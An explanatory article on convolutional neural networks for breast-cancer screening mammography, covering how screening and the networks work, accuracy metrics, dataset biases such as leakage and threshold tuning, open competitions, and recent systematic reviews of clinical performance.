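# Convolutional neural networks in mammography screening: reported accuracy, dataset bias and use in clinics

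## How mammograms are screened, what the networks compute and how accuracy is counted

Screening mammography is regular X-ray imaging of the breasts, offered to women without symptoms so that doctors can find and treat cancers early. A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns small image filters from labelled examples and combines them, layer by layer, into a score. For a mammogram, a higher score should mean a greater chance of cancer. *Deep convolutional neural networks for mammography* (Abdelhafiz, Yang and colleagues, 2019) traces the first CNNs for breast images to 1995 and shows that the number of studies rose steeply from 2016.

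*Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Detection on Screening Mammography* (Shen, Margolies and colleagues, 2019) describes more than a decade of stagnation after commercial computer-aided detection programs for mammography arrived in the 1990s. Those programs typically relied on features that engineers had designed by hand, and they did not make radiologists significantly more accurate. A CNN instead learns its features from training examples.

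Readers examine many mammograms, and most are normal. England's programme invites women from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday every three years. In 2024/25 it screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). On average, a reader there checks about 110 examinations for each cancer the programme finds.

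### From the X-ray room to the biopsy

At a screening visit, a radiographer takes two views of each breast, making four images per examination. The craniocaudal view is taken from above, and the mediolateral oblique view is taken at an angle from the side and shows more of the tissue towards the armpit. Many American clinics also use tomosynthesis, in which the machine takes X-rays from several angles and a computer assembles them into a stack of thin slices.

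In the United States a single radiologist normally reads each examination. The European standard is double reading with arbitration, in which two readers assess each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In England, the government guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, makes double reading mandatory and requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year. Readers should have the woman's earlier mammograms to hand if the service holds them. A panel can replace the third reader. Some services also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged, to lower a high recall rate. The two readings are not always independent, because English services can choose whether the second reader sees the first reader's opinion.

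A second reader finds more cancers but also adds false-positive recalls. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 women whose second reader did not know the first reader's verdict. The first readers found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women. Adding the second readers raised that to 7.0, or 82 more cancers, along with 530 more women recalled who did not have cancer. Arbitration is meant to reduce those extra recalls. An arbitrator can overrule a reader's suspicion but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

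The overall benefit of double reading is less settled than its use in screening suggests. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimate that among 1,000 women, seven of them with cancer, double reading with consensus or arbitration finds six cancers and produces 40 false alarms, while single reading finds five cancers and produces 50 false alarms. This estimate is based on three studies of film mammography. A separate comparison in the same document, based on four studies, found about 8% more recalls with double reading, with a margin of error that includes no change.

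Recall means an invitation to a further appointment, not a diagnosis. In England, recalled women have triple assessment, which *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* describes as further imaging, a clinical examination and, if the findings call for it, a needle biopsy. Most recalled women do not have a biopsy. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) includes 1.84 million ordinary digital screening examinations from American community practice between 2011 and 2018. Radiologists recalled women after 10.3% of these examinations. About 1.4% of the examinations led to a biopsy, and just under a third of those biopsies found cancer.

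Readers look for four kinds of finding. A mass is a lump with a visible outline. Calcifications are specks of calcium, harmless in most women but suspicious if they cluster in certain patterns. An asymmetry is an area of tissue with no counterpart in the other breast, and architectural distortion is tissue that looks pulled or puckered without an obvious lump. Wu, Phang and colleagues (2019) assembled a test set at New York University for *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*. The 62 breasts with cancer in that set contained 26 calcifications, 21 masses, 12 asymmetries and 4 distortions.

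Some cancers show none of these signs. Fat lets X-rays through and looks dark, while glandular and fibrous tissue absorbs more of them and looks white. Most tumours are also white, so a tumour inside dense tissue may have no visible edge. Radiologists classed about 45% of breasts in Onega and colleagues' data as heterogeneously or extremely dense. Wu and colleagues asked radiologists to review the mammograms of women who had had a biopsy and mark the lesion. Even knowing the pathology result, the radiologists could not do this in about a third of the examinations, because only ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging had shown the lesion. Neither radiologists nor software can be expected to find much in those mammograms.

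### What a CNN does with a mammogram

A digital mammogram is a grid of brightness values, typically 4,000 by 3,000. The first layer of a CNN slides a set of filters across this grid. Each filter is a smaller grid of numbers called weights, often three by three. At every position, the program multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives a large sum wherever the image changes from dark to bright, left to right, so it marks vertical edges. Another filter might respond to isolated bright dots.

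The sums from one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map, a new image that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. For an image W pixels wide and a filter N pixels wide that moves S pixels at a time, with P blank pixels added at each border, the map is (W − N + 2P)/S + 1 values wide. With W = 4,000, N = 3, P = 1 and S = 1, the map is also 4,000 values wide. The program then sets every negative value in the map to zero, a step called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without this or a similar nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one layer of larger filters.

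The next step is pooling, most commonly by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which reduces a 4,000 by 3,000 map to 2,000 by 1,500. Small shifts in a lesion's position then make little difference. The next layer slides its own filters over the stack of pooled maps and combines edges and dots into corners and textures, which later layers combine into larger structures. Each value in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the original image.

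The final steps reduce the mammogram to a score. In the network of Wu and colleagues, the last filter layer produces 256 feature maps of 42 by 31 values for each craniocaudal view. The program averages each map, which leaves 256 numbers per view, and further layers weight and combine these numbers into raw outputs. The softmax formula then converts the raw outputs into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the raw output for "cancer" is 2 and the one for "no cancer" is 0, the cancer score is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

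Training starts with weights that are random or come from a network trained for another purpose, and adjusts them to reduce errors. The program scores a labelled mammogram and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the score it gave to the right answer. If the mammogram shows cancer, a cancer score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Wu and colleagues trained 6.1 million weights this way, using four examinations at a time. They stopped when the network had gone 20 rounds without improving on a separate set of examinations, to reduce the risk of it memorising the training images.

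Cancers are so rare in screening that a random sample of examinations would contain very few. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their network on equal numbers of examinations with and without a biopsy in each round, and most developers do something similar. After such training, a score of 0.5 does not mean that a woman who comes for screening has a 50% chance of cancer. The operating threshold, the score above which the system flags a mammogram, has to be chosen using data from women similar to those being screened.

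### Tiny lesions in very large images

Researchers developed the standard CNNs for photographs, in which the object usually fills much of the frame and can be recognised from a thumbnail. Shen and colleagues point out that a suspicious area in a mammogram may measure only 100 by 100 pixels in an image of 4,000 by 3,000, which is less than a thousandth of its surface. Shrinking the image to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for photographs, leaves the lesion about six pixels high and seven wide, and individual calcifications disappear.

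Geras, Wolfson and colleagues (2017), in *High-Resolution Breast Cancer Screening with Multi-View Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 886,000 images to test how resolution affects a network's results, which were best at the original resolution. Their network predicted the category a radiologist had assigned to the examination, not whether the woman had cancer, so the experiment is evidence about how much detail is needed to imitate a radiologist.

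Training on full-resolution mammograms is limited by the memory of graphics processors. Wu and colleagues therefore gave their network only 16 filters in the first layer, where the feature maps are largest, instead of the usual 64. Shen and colleagues shrank their images to 1,152 by 896 pixels and trained in two steps. They first trained a network on patches of 224 by 224 pixels, some taken around lesions that radiologists had outlined and some from the background. The network learned to sort these patches into five classes: background, benign mass, malignant mass, benign calcification and malignant calcification.

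The second step applies the patch network to a whole mammogram, which is possible because its filters work on an image of any size. This gives a grid of outputs instead of one, in effect a map of how suspicious each area looks. Shen and colleagues added more layers on top and continued training the whole network using only the label of the complete image. Hospitals can extract these labels, "cancer" or "no cancer", from their records, whereas outlines of lesions are scarce and expensive because a radiologist must draw them.

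Wu and colleagues trained the two networks separately. Their patch network moves across the full-resolution image and produces two heatmaps, one for malignant and one for benign findings, which the whole-breast network receives as extra layers of the image. Because the patch network never needs a whole mammogram in memory, it can be much deeper, but training cannot use errors in the final score to correct it. The heatmaps improved the results, more for malignant findings than for benign ones.

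Wu and colleagues compared four ways for a network to combine the four views: scoring each image separately, joining the two views of each breast, joining the same view of the left and right breasts, and merging all four at once. Joining left and right performed best on the validation data, though the differences were small. It also resembles how a radiologist looks for asymmetry. The researchers found that a network trained on both views together tends to rely on the more informative craniocaudal view and underuse the oblique one, so they trained the two branches with separate penalties and averaged their scores.

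Biopsy labels were the scarcest resource, available for 4,844 training examinations. Wu and colleagues first trained the network to predict radiologists' initial assessments, which are much less reliable than biopsies but far more plentiful, and then retrained it on the biopsy results. The initial training improved every version of the network they tried. Shen and colleagues instead started from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million everyday photographs. They made its layers trainable in stages, from the top down, to preserve the general edge and texture filters at the bottom.

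More recent work extends this by pretraining on very large sets of mammograms. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a network trained on 679,911 mammogram images, partly by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels because the training signal comes from the images themselves. *Mammo-FM* (2025) was trained on 821,326 mammograms together with text to match images with the words that describe them. *MV-MLM* (2025) adds a second matching task, between the two views of the same breast. Its developers had no radiologists' reports, only tables of patient and examination details.

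Some of the newer systems also use transformers, which divide an image into pieces and compute how much each piece should influence every other piece. A transformer can therefore relate distant parts of an image from the start, whereas a CNN does so only in its deep layers. This is appealing for mammography because the same lesion appears in different places in the two views. *GLAM* (2025) cites work by Manigrasso, Morra and colleagues that investigated transformers for this multi-view problem. Convolution is still in use, however. In *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography*, Park, Witowski and colleagues (2025) adapted a convolutional object detector and trained it on about 500,000 examinations. A second version, trained on 768,493 examinations with more outlined lesions, got better results on the larger outside datasets. Since both the number of examinations and the labelling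 changed, it is hard to say which caused the improvement.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the rest

Once a threshold is fixed, every examination falls into one of four groups: cancers flagged, cancers missed, healthy women flagged and healthy women cleared. The usual measures are all fractions of these counts. The table gives them for the 1,843,591 digital examinations of Onega and colleagues, each read by one American radiologist working alone.

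| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the test flags | 9,822 / 11,212 | 87.6% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the test clears | 1,652,649 / 1,832,379 | 90.2% |
| Recall rate | Share of screened women called back | 189,552 / 1,843,591 | 10.3% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 9,822 / 1,843.591 | 5.3 |
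| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 9,822 / 189,552 | 5.2% |

The PPV is only 5.2% despite a specificity of 90% because cancer is rare among the women screened. The PPV of software also depends on how common cancer is in the mammograms it reads. Suppose developers test a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 mammograms, half of them with cancer. It would flag 450 of the 500 mammograms with cancer and 50 of the 500 without, so 450 of its 500 flags would be correct and its PPV would be 90%.

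Now give the same system 10,000 women who come for screening, 70 of whom have cancer. It flags 63 of the 70. Of the 9,930 healthy women it wrongly flags 10%, which is 993. There are 1,056 alarms and 63 of them are right, a PPV of about 6%. Nothing about the system has changed. In general, with p for the share of women who have cancer,

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

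The formula also shows that raising specificity would increase PPV more than raising sensitivity. If the system found all 70 cancers, its PPV would rise only to 6.6%. If its specificity rose from 90% to 95%, its PPV would nearly double, to 11%. The double-reading study above shows the same effect in real data. Its first readers detected cancer at a rate not far from the American one, but raised only 23 false alarms per 1,000 women, against about 97 in the American data, and 21% of the women they recalled had cancer.

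Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is close to useless here. The system in the example gives the correct answer for 9,000 of the 10,000 women, but a program that cleared everybody would be correct for 9,930 and would miss every cancer.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, because the system catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without cancer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two women with cancer score 0.9 and 0.4, and four healthy women score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the woman with cancer has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs, giving an AUC of 0.875. With ten times as many healthy women and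 the same spread of scores, 70 of 80 pairs would be in the right order and the AUC would still be 0.875, which is why prevalence does not affect it.

The AUC does depend on how hard the cases are, both those with cancer and those without. A test set full of large, obvious tumours gives a higher AUC than one made up of typical screening cancers, whose median size in the American data was 13 millimetres for invasive tumours. The network of Wu and colleagues had an AUC of 0.895 on the whole screening population and 0.850 on the women who had gone on to biopsy. The cancers were the same in both calculations, since a breast could be labelled as having cancer only after a biopsy. But in the biopsied group, most of the breasts without cancer had something suspicious enough to need a biopsy, so they were harder to tell apart from the cancers. AUCs from different test sets are therefore a poor guide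 to which system is better.

A high AUC does not show how well a network performs at the threshold a clinic would use. Park and colleagues report an AUC of 0.945 and a threshold that would have let radiologists skip 43.8% of examinations without missing a cancer. They chose that threshold by finding the lowest score of any cancer in the test set, so sensitivity on that set had to be 100%. Measuring how many cancers would score below the threshold in practice requires testing it on a new group of women.

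### How anyone knows who had cancer

All of these calculations require knowing which women had cancer. A biopsy can show whether a recalled woman has cancer, but women with normal results aren't biopsied, so the only evidence is what happens to them later. A breast cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one is called an interval cancer, and the earlier mammogram counts as a miss.

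Measured sensitivity depends on how long women are followed after screening. Onega and colleagues followed them for 12 months and counted 0.8 missed cancers per 1,000 examinations. England follows them for 36 months, the full gap between invitations. Its guidance on interval cancers, also titled *Breast screening*, gives a figure of approximately 3 per 1,000 women screened, alongside about 9 found at screening. On those rounded numbers, English screening detects 9 cancers out of 12, a sensitivity of 75% compared with the American 87.6%. Many of the cancers that appear in the third year were probably too small to see, or absent, at the time of the screen, so the lower figure does not show that English readers are worse. The European Commission reviewers marked down their own evidence on double reading partly because the studies had followed women for different periods of one, two and three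 years.

English services re-examine the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers. About 80% show no visible cancer, 13% show changes so subtle that most readers would have judged them normal, and 7% show a cancer that most readers would have caught. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* similarly reports that 20–25% were visible to reviewers who knew what they were looking for. If those reviewers are right, even a flawless reader would catch only a minority of interval cancers at screening, although a network might pick up signs that people do not recognise.

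Follow-up also affects what a network learns. Wu and colleagues labelled a breast as cancerous if a biopsy within 120 days of the mammogram confirmed it, and labelled all examinations without a biopsy as free of cancer. If the original radiologist missed a tumour that was found a year later, their data would therefore label the breast as healthy, and a network that correctly flagged it would be counted as wrong. Most of the known cancers in such a collection are also ones that a radiologist noticed. The collection therefore has too few of the cancers that radiologists tend to miss, which makes both the network and the radiologists look more sensitive than they are.

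A slow-growing tumour that no reader notices may cause no symptoms in the woman's lifetime, and then it is never recorded. If a reader or a program finds such a tumour, it adds to the cancer detection rate, and the woman may go through treatment she did not need. A rise in detection alone is therefore ambiguous. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence that the extra cancers mattered, but it takes years to observe, even in a trial that aims only to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

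## High scores on small datasets, and the open competitions that followed

In the 2010s, many researchers who built CNNs for mammography tested them on a few public image collections. *Convolutional neural networks for breast cancer detection in mammography* (Abdelrahman, Al Ghamdi and colleagues, 2021) surveys this work and is now mainly useful as a record of what counted as a good result at the time. Its tables include scores that radiologists do not reach in practice. One system had 100% sensitivity and 94% specificity on the INbreast collection, while the American radiologists in Onega and colleagues' data had 87.6% sensitivity and 90.2% specificity. Other systems had AUCs of 0.99 on DDSM and 0.98 on MIAS, two older collections.

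The survey sorts the papers by four tasks, not all of which concern cancer directly. Density classification means grading how much glandular and fibrous tissue a breast contains, with a radiologist's grade taken as the correct answer. Asymmetry detection compares the left and right breasts. For calcifications and masses, some systems only locate findings, others classify already located findings as benign or malignant, and some do both. Abdelrahman and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of each approach as well as its scores, but a reader who looks only at the scores will compare systems that do different jobs.

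### The collections

| Collection | Size | Type of image | Normal mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| INbreast | 115 cases, 410 images | Digital, from one hospital in Portugal | Some |
| DDSM | 2,620 cases | Scanned film, from several American hospitals | 695 cases |
| CBIS-DDSM | 1,566 women | Scanned film, selected from DDSM | None |
| MIAS | 322 images of 161 women | Scanned film, one view of each breast | About two thirds of the images |

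CBIS-DDSM is a tidied version of DDSM with lesion outlines and verified pathology results, according to *Artificial intelligence with deep learning in nuclear medicine and radiology*. Researchers still use it widely because outlines are expensive to make. All four collections are very small compared with a screening programme. England's programme finds more than 19,000 cancers a year, while DDSM contains fewer than 1,000.

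Scores on these collections have kept rising since 2021, and some systems that average several networks now reach an AUC of 1.0 on INbreast. These scores don't show progress towards a perfect reader, because several separate problems make them misleading, and a single paper can have all of them.

### Why the scores do not carry over to screening

Many systems of this period classified small squares that the developers had cut out around known lesions, so they did not have to search the whole mammogram, which is most of the work in screening. A mammogram of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels holds 1,200 squares of 100 by 100 pixels. If a classifier wrongly flags one normal square in a thousand, and its errors on different squares are independent, the chance that it flags nothing on a normal mammogram is 0.999 to the power of 1,200, or about 30%. About 70% of normal mammograms would then have a false alarm.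 To reduce that to 10%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one normal square in 11,000. A test on a few hundred cropped lesions cannot measure an error rate that low.

Collections with few or no normal cases have a related problem. Every woman in CBIS-DDSM had a finding marked by a radiologist, so a network tested on it only has to separate malignant findings from benign ones. In one respect this is harder than screening, as the lower AUC of Wu and colleagues' network among biopsied women showed. But the test doesn't measure how often the network would flag women with nothing wrong, who make up nearly everyone at a screening clinic.

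*Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection* (Añez, Conti and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution about CBIS-DDSM. The researchers trained several kinds of program on this dataset. The best was ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers, which had an AUC of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 89%. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and works from a list of measurements instead of pixels, reached an AUC of 0.90. In the researchers' analysis, the measurements that mattered most to XGBoost were simple ones, the overall brightness of the image and its size.

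Image brightness and size do not describe a tumour, though size may partly reflect how large the lesion was if someone cropped the image to fit it. Both may also differ between the scanners and hospitals that supplied the films, so a program could be learning which hospital a woman attended. That would be shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that is associated with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. Either way, if a program can reach 0.90 mostly from brightness and size, a CNN's 0.95 on the same images is weaker evidence that it recognises cancer.

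**Data leakage** occurs when information about the test cases gets into the training data. In mammography, this information usually comes from other images of the same woman. If a developer assigns images to the training and test sets at random, a woman's four images are often divided between the two. With 80% of the images used for training, the chance that the training set contains at least one other image of the woman in a given test image is 1 − 0.2³, or over 99%. In MIAS, which has two images per woman, it is 80%.

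If images of the same woman appear in both the training and test sets, the network can recognise her. Her breasts have the same texture in every view, and the same machine took all the pictures. A network that has learned to associate this texture with cancer will classify her test image correctly without finding the tumour. Developers can make this worse by enlarging a small collection with rotated, cropped and flipped copies before they split it, because copies of one picture then end up in both sets. Assigning each woman, with all her images and copies, to only one set prevents this.

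Even when a dataset is split by woman, the test images come from the same hospital as the training images, with the same machines and referral habits. Shen and colleagues retrained several networks on part of INbreast and averaged them to reach an AUC of 0.98 on INbreast. This is a fair measure of how well the networks adapt to a new hospital with some labelled cases from it, but not of how well they would do there without any. External validation measures that by testing a finished system on data from places that supplied none of its training data. Añez and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, nearly all from the previous few years, and found that most relied on internal validation.

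Choosing the operating threshold on the test data also inflates results. Developers commonly report results at the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If a program gave random scores to 30 women with cancer and 30 without, its sensitivity and specificity would add up to 100% on average at any threshold fixed beforehand, but to about 115% on average at the threshold that looked best on those 60 women. Results for a program with real skill are inflated too, though usually by less, and the inflation shrinks as the test set grows.

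The practice of tuning a system on its test cases has continued beyond the small datasets. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests of deep-learning systems on women who came for screening. Two studies of commercial systems in Turkey, with 110 and 105 cancers, chose the threshold with the best Youden index on the same women they used to report sensitivity and specificity.

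Measured sensitivity is also uncertain when a test set contains few cancers. If a system finds all 30 cancers in a test set, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but its true miss rate could be well above zero. A system that misses a fraction q of cancers has a (1 − q)³⁰ chance of missing none of the 30, which is about 4% for q = 10%. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%, which here is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of cancers gives approximately the same limit.

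A system that finds all 30 cancers in a test set could still miss about one in ten in wider use. A developer who holds back a fifth of INbreast for testing has 23 cases, only some of them with cancer. To show that a system misses no more than 1% of cancers, it would have to find every cancer in a test set containing about 300. At the English detection rate of 9 per 1,000 women, collecting that many would take more than 33,000 screening examinations.

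### The DREAM challenge

Open competitions on screening data removed several of these problems. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the Digital Mammography DREAM challenge, in which 126 teams from 44 countries competed between September 2016 and November 2017. The images came from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health provider, and the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. They were whole examinations from women who had come for screening, and the organisers knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 12 months.

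Entrants could not download the data, so they sent in their programs, which the organisers trained and scored on their own computers. This protected the women's privacy and prevented teams from looking at the test images, tuning a threshold on them or training on them by accident. The organisers used about 70% of the American examinations for training and held back the rest. No team trained on the Swedish examinations, so they served as external validation. In one part of the competition the programs received only the current images, while in another they could also use earlier mammograms and facts about the woman, such as her age.

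Schaffter and colleagues set each program's threshold so that it caught the same share of cancers as the radiologists had, then compared the specificity of the programs with that of the radiologists.

| | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 144,231 | 166,578 |
| Examinations followed by cancer within 12 months | 952 | 780 |
| AUC of the best program | 0.858 | 0.903 |
| Sensitivity, the same for program and radiologists | 85.9% | 83.9% |
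| Specificity of the best program | 66.2% | 81.2% |
| Specificity of the radiologists | 90.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists would have recalled far fewer women without cancer than the best program. Among 1,000 such women in the United States, the program would have recalled 338 and the radiologists 95. In Sweden, where the program was compared with the joint verdict of two readers, it would have recalled 188 and the readers 15. That is more than ten times as many false alarms, even though the program's AUC of 0.903 was close to the numbers in the 2021 survey.

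Part of the gap comes from how cancers were recorded. A cancer flagged by the program alone counted as a correct detection only if it was found by other means within a year. This favours the radiologists, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap of 17 to 24 percentage points in specificity.

After the competition, the organisers brought the leading teams together, combined their programs into one score, an ensemble, and added the American radiologist's own decision to recall or not. This combination had an AUC of 0.942. At the radiologists' sensitivity, its specificity was 92.0%, against 90.5% for the radiologists alone, or about 15 fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Schaffter and colleagues claimed this benefit for screening with a single reader, as in the United States, and concluded that no single program had beaten the radiologists.

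A test in another American health system did not reproduce the gain. In *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation by Artificial Intelligence*, Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022) ran the combined programs on 37,317 examinations in Los Angeles. The programs alone had an AUC of 0.85. Combining them with the radiologists' decisions gave results no better than those of the radiologists on their own.

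### The RSNA challenge

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a larger competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, from November 2022 to February 2023. The training images came from Emory University in Atlanta and from the screening programme of the Australian state of Victoria. The training set contained about 54,700 images from some 11,900 women, and about 2% of the images showed a breast with cancer. This time entrants could download the training set, but the organisers kept the test set private.

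Chen, Partridge and colleagues (2025) analysed the entries in *Performance of Algorithms Submitted in the 2023 RSNA Screening Mammography Breast Cancer Detection AI Challenge*. They ran 1,537 working programs on 5,415 women, counting each breast separately. Median sensitivity was 27.6% and median specificity was 98.7%. The best program found 48.6% of the cancers. It flagged 1.5% of the breasts, and 64.6% of those flags were correct.

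A program that misses half the cancers sounds useless, but the scoring rule pushed entrants in this direction. Kaggle ranked them by a version of the F1 score, which in its basic form is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cancers flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cancers missed. The formula gives a false alarm the same penalty as a missed cancer. No screening programme makes that trade. The first readers in the double-reading study in the previous section raised nearly four false alarms for every cancer they found. An entrant who wanted to win had to set the threshold so high that the program kept quiet unless it was fairly sure. The results of the RSNA challenge are therefore hard to compare with those of DREAM, where Schaffter and colleagues fixed the sensitivity at the level of real radiologists.

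Combining programs helped here too. Chen and colleagues' combination of the best three found 60.7% of the cancers while flagging 2.4% of the breasts, and the best ten together found 67.8% while flagging 3.5%. The researchers judged the ten-program ensemble to be close to an average screening radiologist in Europe or Australia, but no radiologist read the same test cases. The figures probably also overstate its performance slightly, because the researchers chose the ten programs by their ranking on the same test images. The test set had around 215 cancers, so the margin of error on the best program's sensitivity is about 7 percentage points either way, enough to change the order of many of the leading entries.

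The proportion of cancers in the test set was about four times that in a screening population. At a specificity of 97.8%, about 39% of the cases the ten-program ensemble flagged were cancer. With 9 cancers per 1,000 women, that share would fall to about 12%, compared with 21% for the first readers in the double-reading study.

### What the recent reviews find

Lastrucci, Iosca and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Breast Imaging*, counted 1,748 publications on artificial intelligence in mammography in PubMed up to 2024, 1,042 of them from the last five years. About one in eight was a review. Lastrucci and colleagues summarised 28 systematic reviews and concluded that the software performs about as well as radiologists overall, especially when a person also reads the images. They added that most of the underlying studies were retrospective, meaning researchers ran the software on old mammograms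 whose outcomes they already knew, and that certain machines and clinics were over-represented.

A review of reviews inherits the flaws of the primary studies, so Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed those directly, under strict criteria. Studies had to involve women who came for screening, with cancers confirmed by pathology and negative results confirmed by at least 12 months of follow-up. The reviewers excluded development studies that used only public benchmark datasets, because these have neither a screening population nor follow-up. Most of the work behind the 2021 survey's highest scores does not meet these criteria. Only a few of the 1,743 records from 2015 to 2025 qualified, and citation searches brought the total to 26 studies, none published before 2019.

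Fourteen of the 26 studies reported an AUC for software working alone. They covered 1.2 million examinations and 9,392 cancers, and all used past mammograms. The pooled AUC was 0.890, and individual results ranged from 0.800 in a Korean screening cohort to 0.950 in an American test of a triage program, which sorts mammograms by urgency.

Ciurescu and colleagues consider this spread more important than the average. To pool the studies, they converted each AUC to a logit, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), so that the calculation could not produce an AUC above 1. The average logit is 2.09, and the true values of different studies vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.48. The prediction interval for a new study is therefore about 1.00 to 3.18 on this scale, or an AUC between 0.731 and 0.960. A screening programme that buys such a system can expect an AUC in that range, and at the bottom of it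 the system would be clearly worse than a radiologist.

For the DREAM challenge, the reviewers counted all 144,231 American examinations and 952 cancers, although the organisers had used most of these for training. The margin of error for that study should therefore be nearly twice as wide as the review reports. This changes the pooled average only slightly, because the studies' results differ by much more than the uncertainty within any one of them.

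Neither publication year nor dataset enrichment explained the disagreement. Newer studies did not have higher AUCs than older ones, so there is no sign in these 14 studies that standalone accuracy improved between 2019 and 2025. Enriched datasets, which have a far larger share of cancers than a screening population, did not give higher AUCs either. The pooled AUC was 0.891 for the five enriched studies and 0.889 for the nine studies of consecutive women. This surprised the reviewers, but prevalence alone does not change an AUC, and researchers who assemble a set for an experiment often pick difficult cases. Five studies are also too few to rule out a difference of several points.

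Nine studies had usable counts for sensitivity and specificity. The summary estimates were 73.3% sensitivity and 92.4% specificity, so the software missed roughly one cancer in four at the thresholds the studies used. Ciurescu and colleagues call this broadly comparable to a single human reader and well short of double reading with arbitration. Three studies set the threshold to match the specificity of human readers, two used the Youden index and four used the vendor's or the program's own cut-off. An American triage program at its default setting had 93.0% sensitivity and 76.3% specificity, while three commercial systems in a British study, set to match one human reader, had 58.9% and 97.9%. A good part of the difference comes from the choice of threshold.

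The reviewers found AUCs for both the software and radiologists on the same cases in only three of the 14 studies. The software scored higher in two of them, with 0.840 against an average of 0.814 for 101 radiologists in a reader study, and 0.80 against 0.74 in Korea. In Australia, on 108,970 screening examinations, it scored 0.83 against the radiologists' 0.93. The Australian comparison uses the most realistic mix of cases, but it also has the bias described above, since who had a biopsy depended on the radiologists' own recalls.

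The reviewers rated each study for risk of bias. Ten of the 26 were at high risk because of how the researchers had chosen the women, and three because they had tuned the threshold on the test data. Only seven studies gave results by breast density, although mammography works worst in dense breasts. Only three described the design of the network, so in most cases a reader cannot tell whether the product is a CNN, a transformer or a mixture. The reviewers rated the certainty of the pooled accuracy figures as very low, the lowest grade in the standard scheme. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier set of studies in a 2021 review for the British screening authorities.

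A retrospective study shows what score the software gives to a mammogram whose outcome is known, while a prospective study shows what happens to women when radiologists work with the software, including whether the radiologists trust it. In retrospective Norwegian data, for example, flagging the 10% of mammograms with the highest scores would have identified 44.6% of the women who later had an interval cancer. But radiologists might not have recalled those women, and further tests might not have found anything.

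Eight studies compared cancer detection with and without the software in actual screening. The reviewers separated the three prospective studies, one of them randomised, from the five that compared different periods, sites or readers.

| Type of study | Studies | Cancer detection rate with software, relative to without (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised or prospective with a planned comparison | 3 | 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55) |
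| Other comparisons in routine screening | 5 | 1.22 (1.08 to 1.37) |

A ratio of 1.22 means 22% more cancers detected. The studies with weaker designs gave a larger and more precise estimate, which Ciurescu and colleagues attribute to confounding. A clinic that introduces software may change other things in the same year, and radiologists who volunteer to use it may differ from those who do not. In the three stronger studies, the increase ranged from 4% to 29%, partly because they used the software in different ways. The reviewers advise against averaging these three results and prefer to rely on the randomised trial. Six studies reported recall rates, which fell in some programmes and rose in others.

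The review by Ciurescu and colleagues may have missed some eligible studies. They searched PubMed and Europe PMC but not Embase or Scopus, two other large databases. They used a fixed set of rules for the first round of sorting, and a check with a second method showed that the rules had caught only 18 of the 24 eligible studies in the records. They added the six missing studies and published the whole log.

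Location was the only factor associated with the AUC. The four European studies had similar AUCs, averaging 0.928. Four from North America averaged 0.906, and the remaining six averaged 0.840. The reviewers do not claim that the software works worse on women outside Europe. The third group combines five studies from Turkey, South Korea, Japan and Australia with the reader study of 101 radiologists, which drew on seven countries, so it does not represent a single region. Three of the four European studies tested systems trained on European mammograms, and this match between training and test data may explain their higher AUCs.

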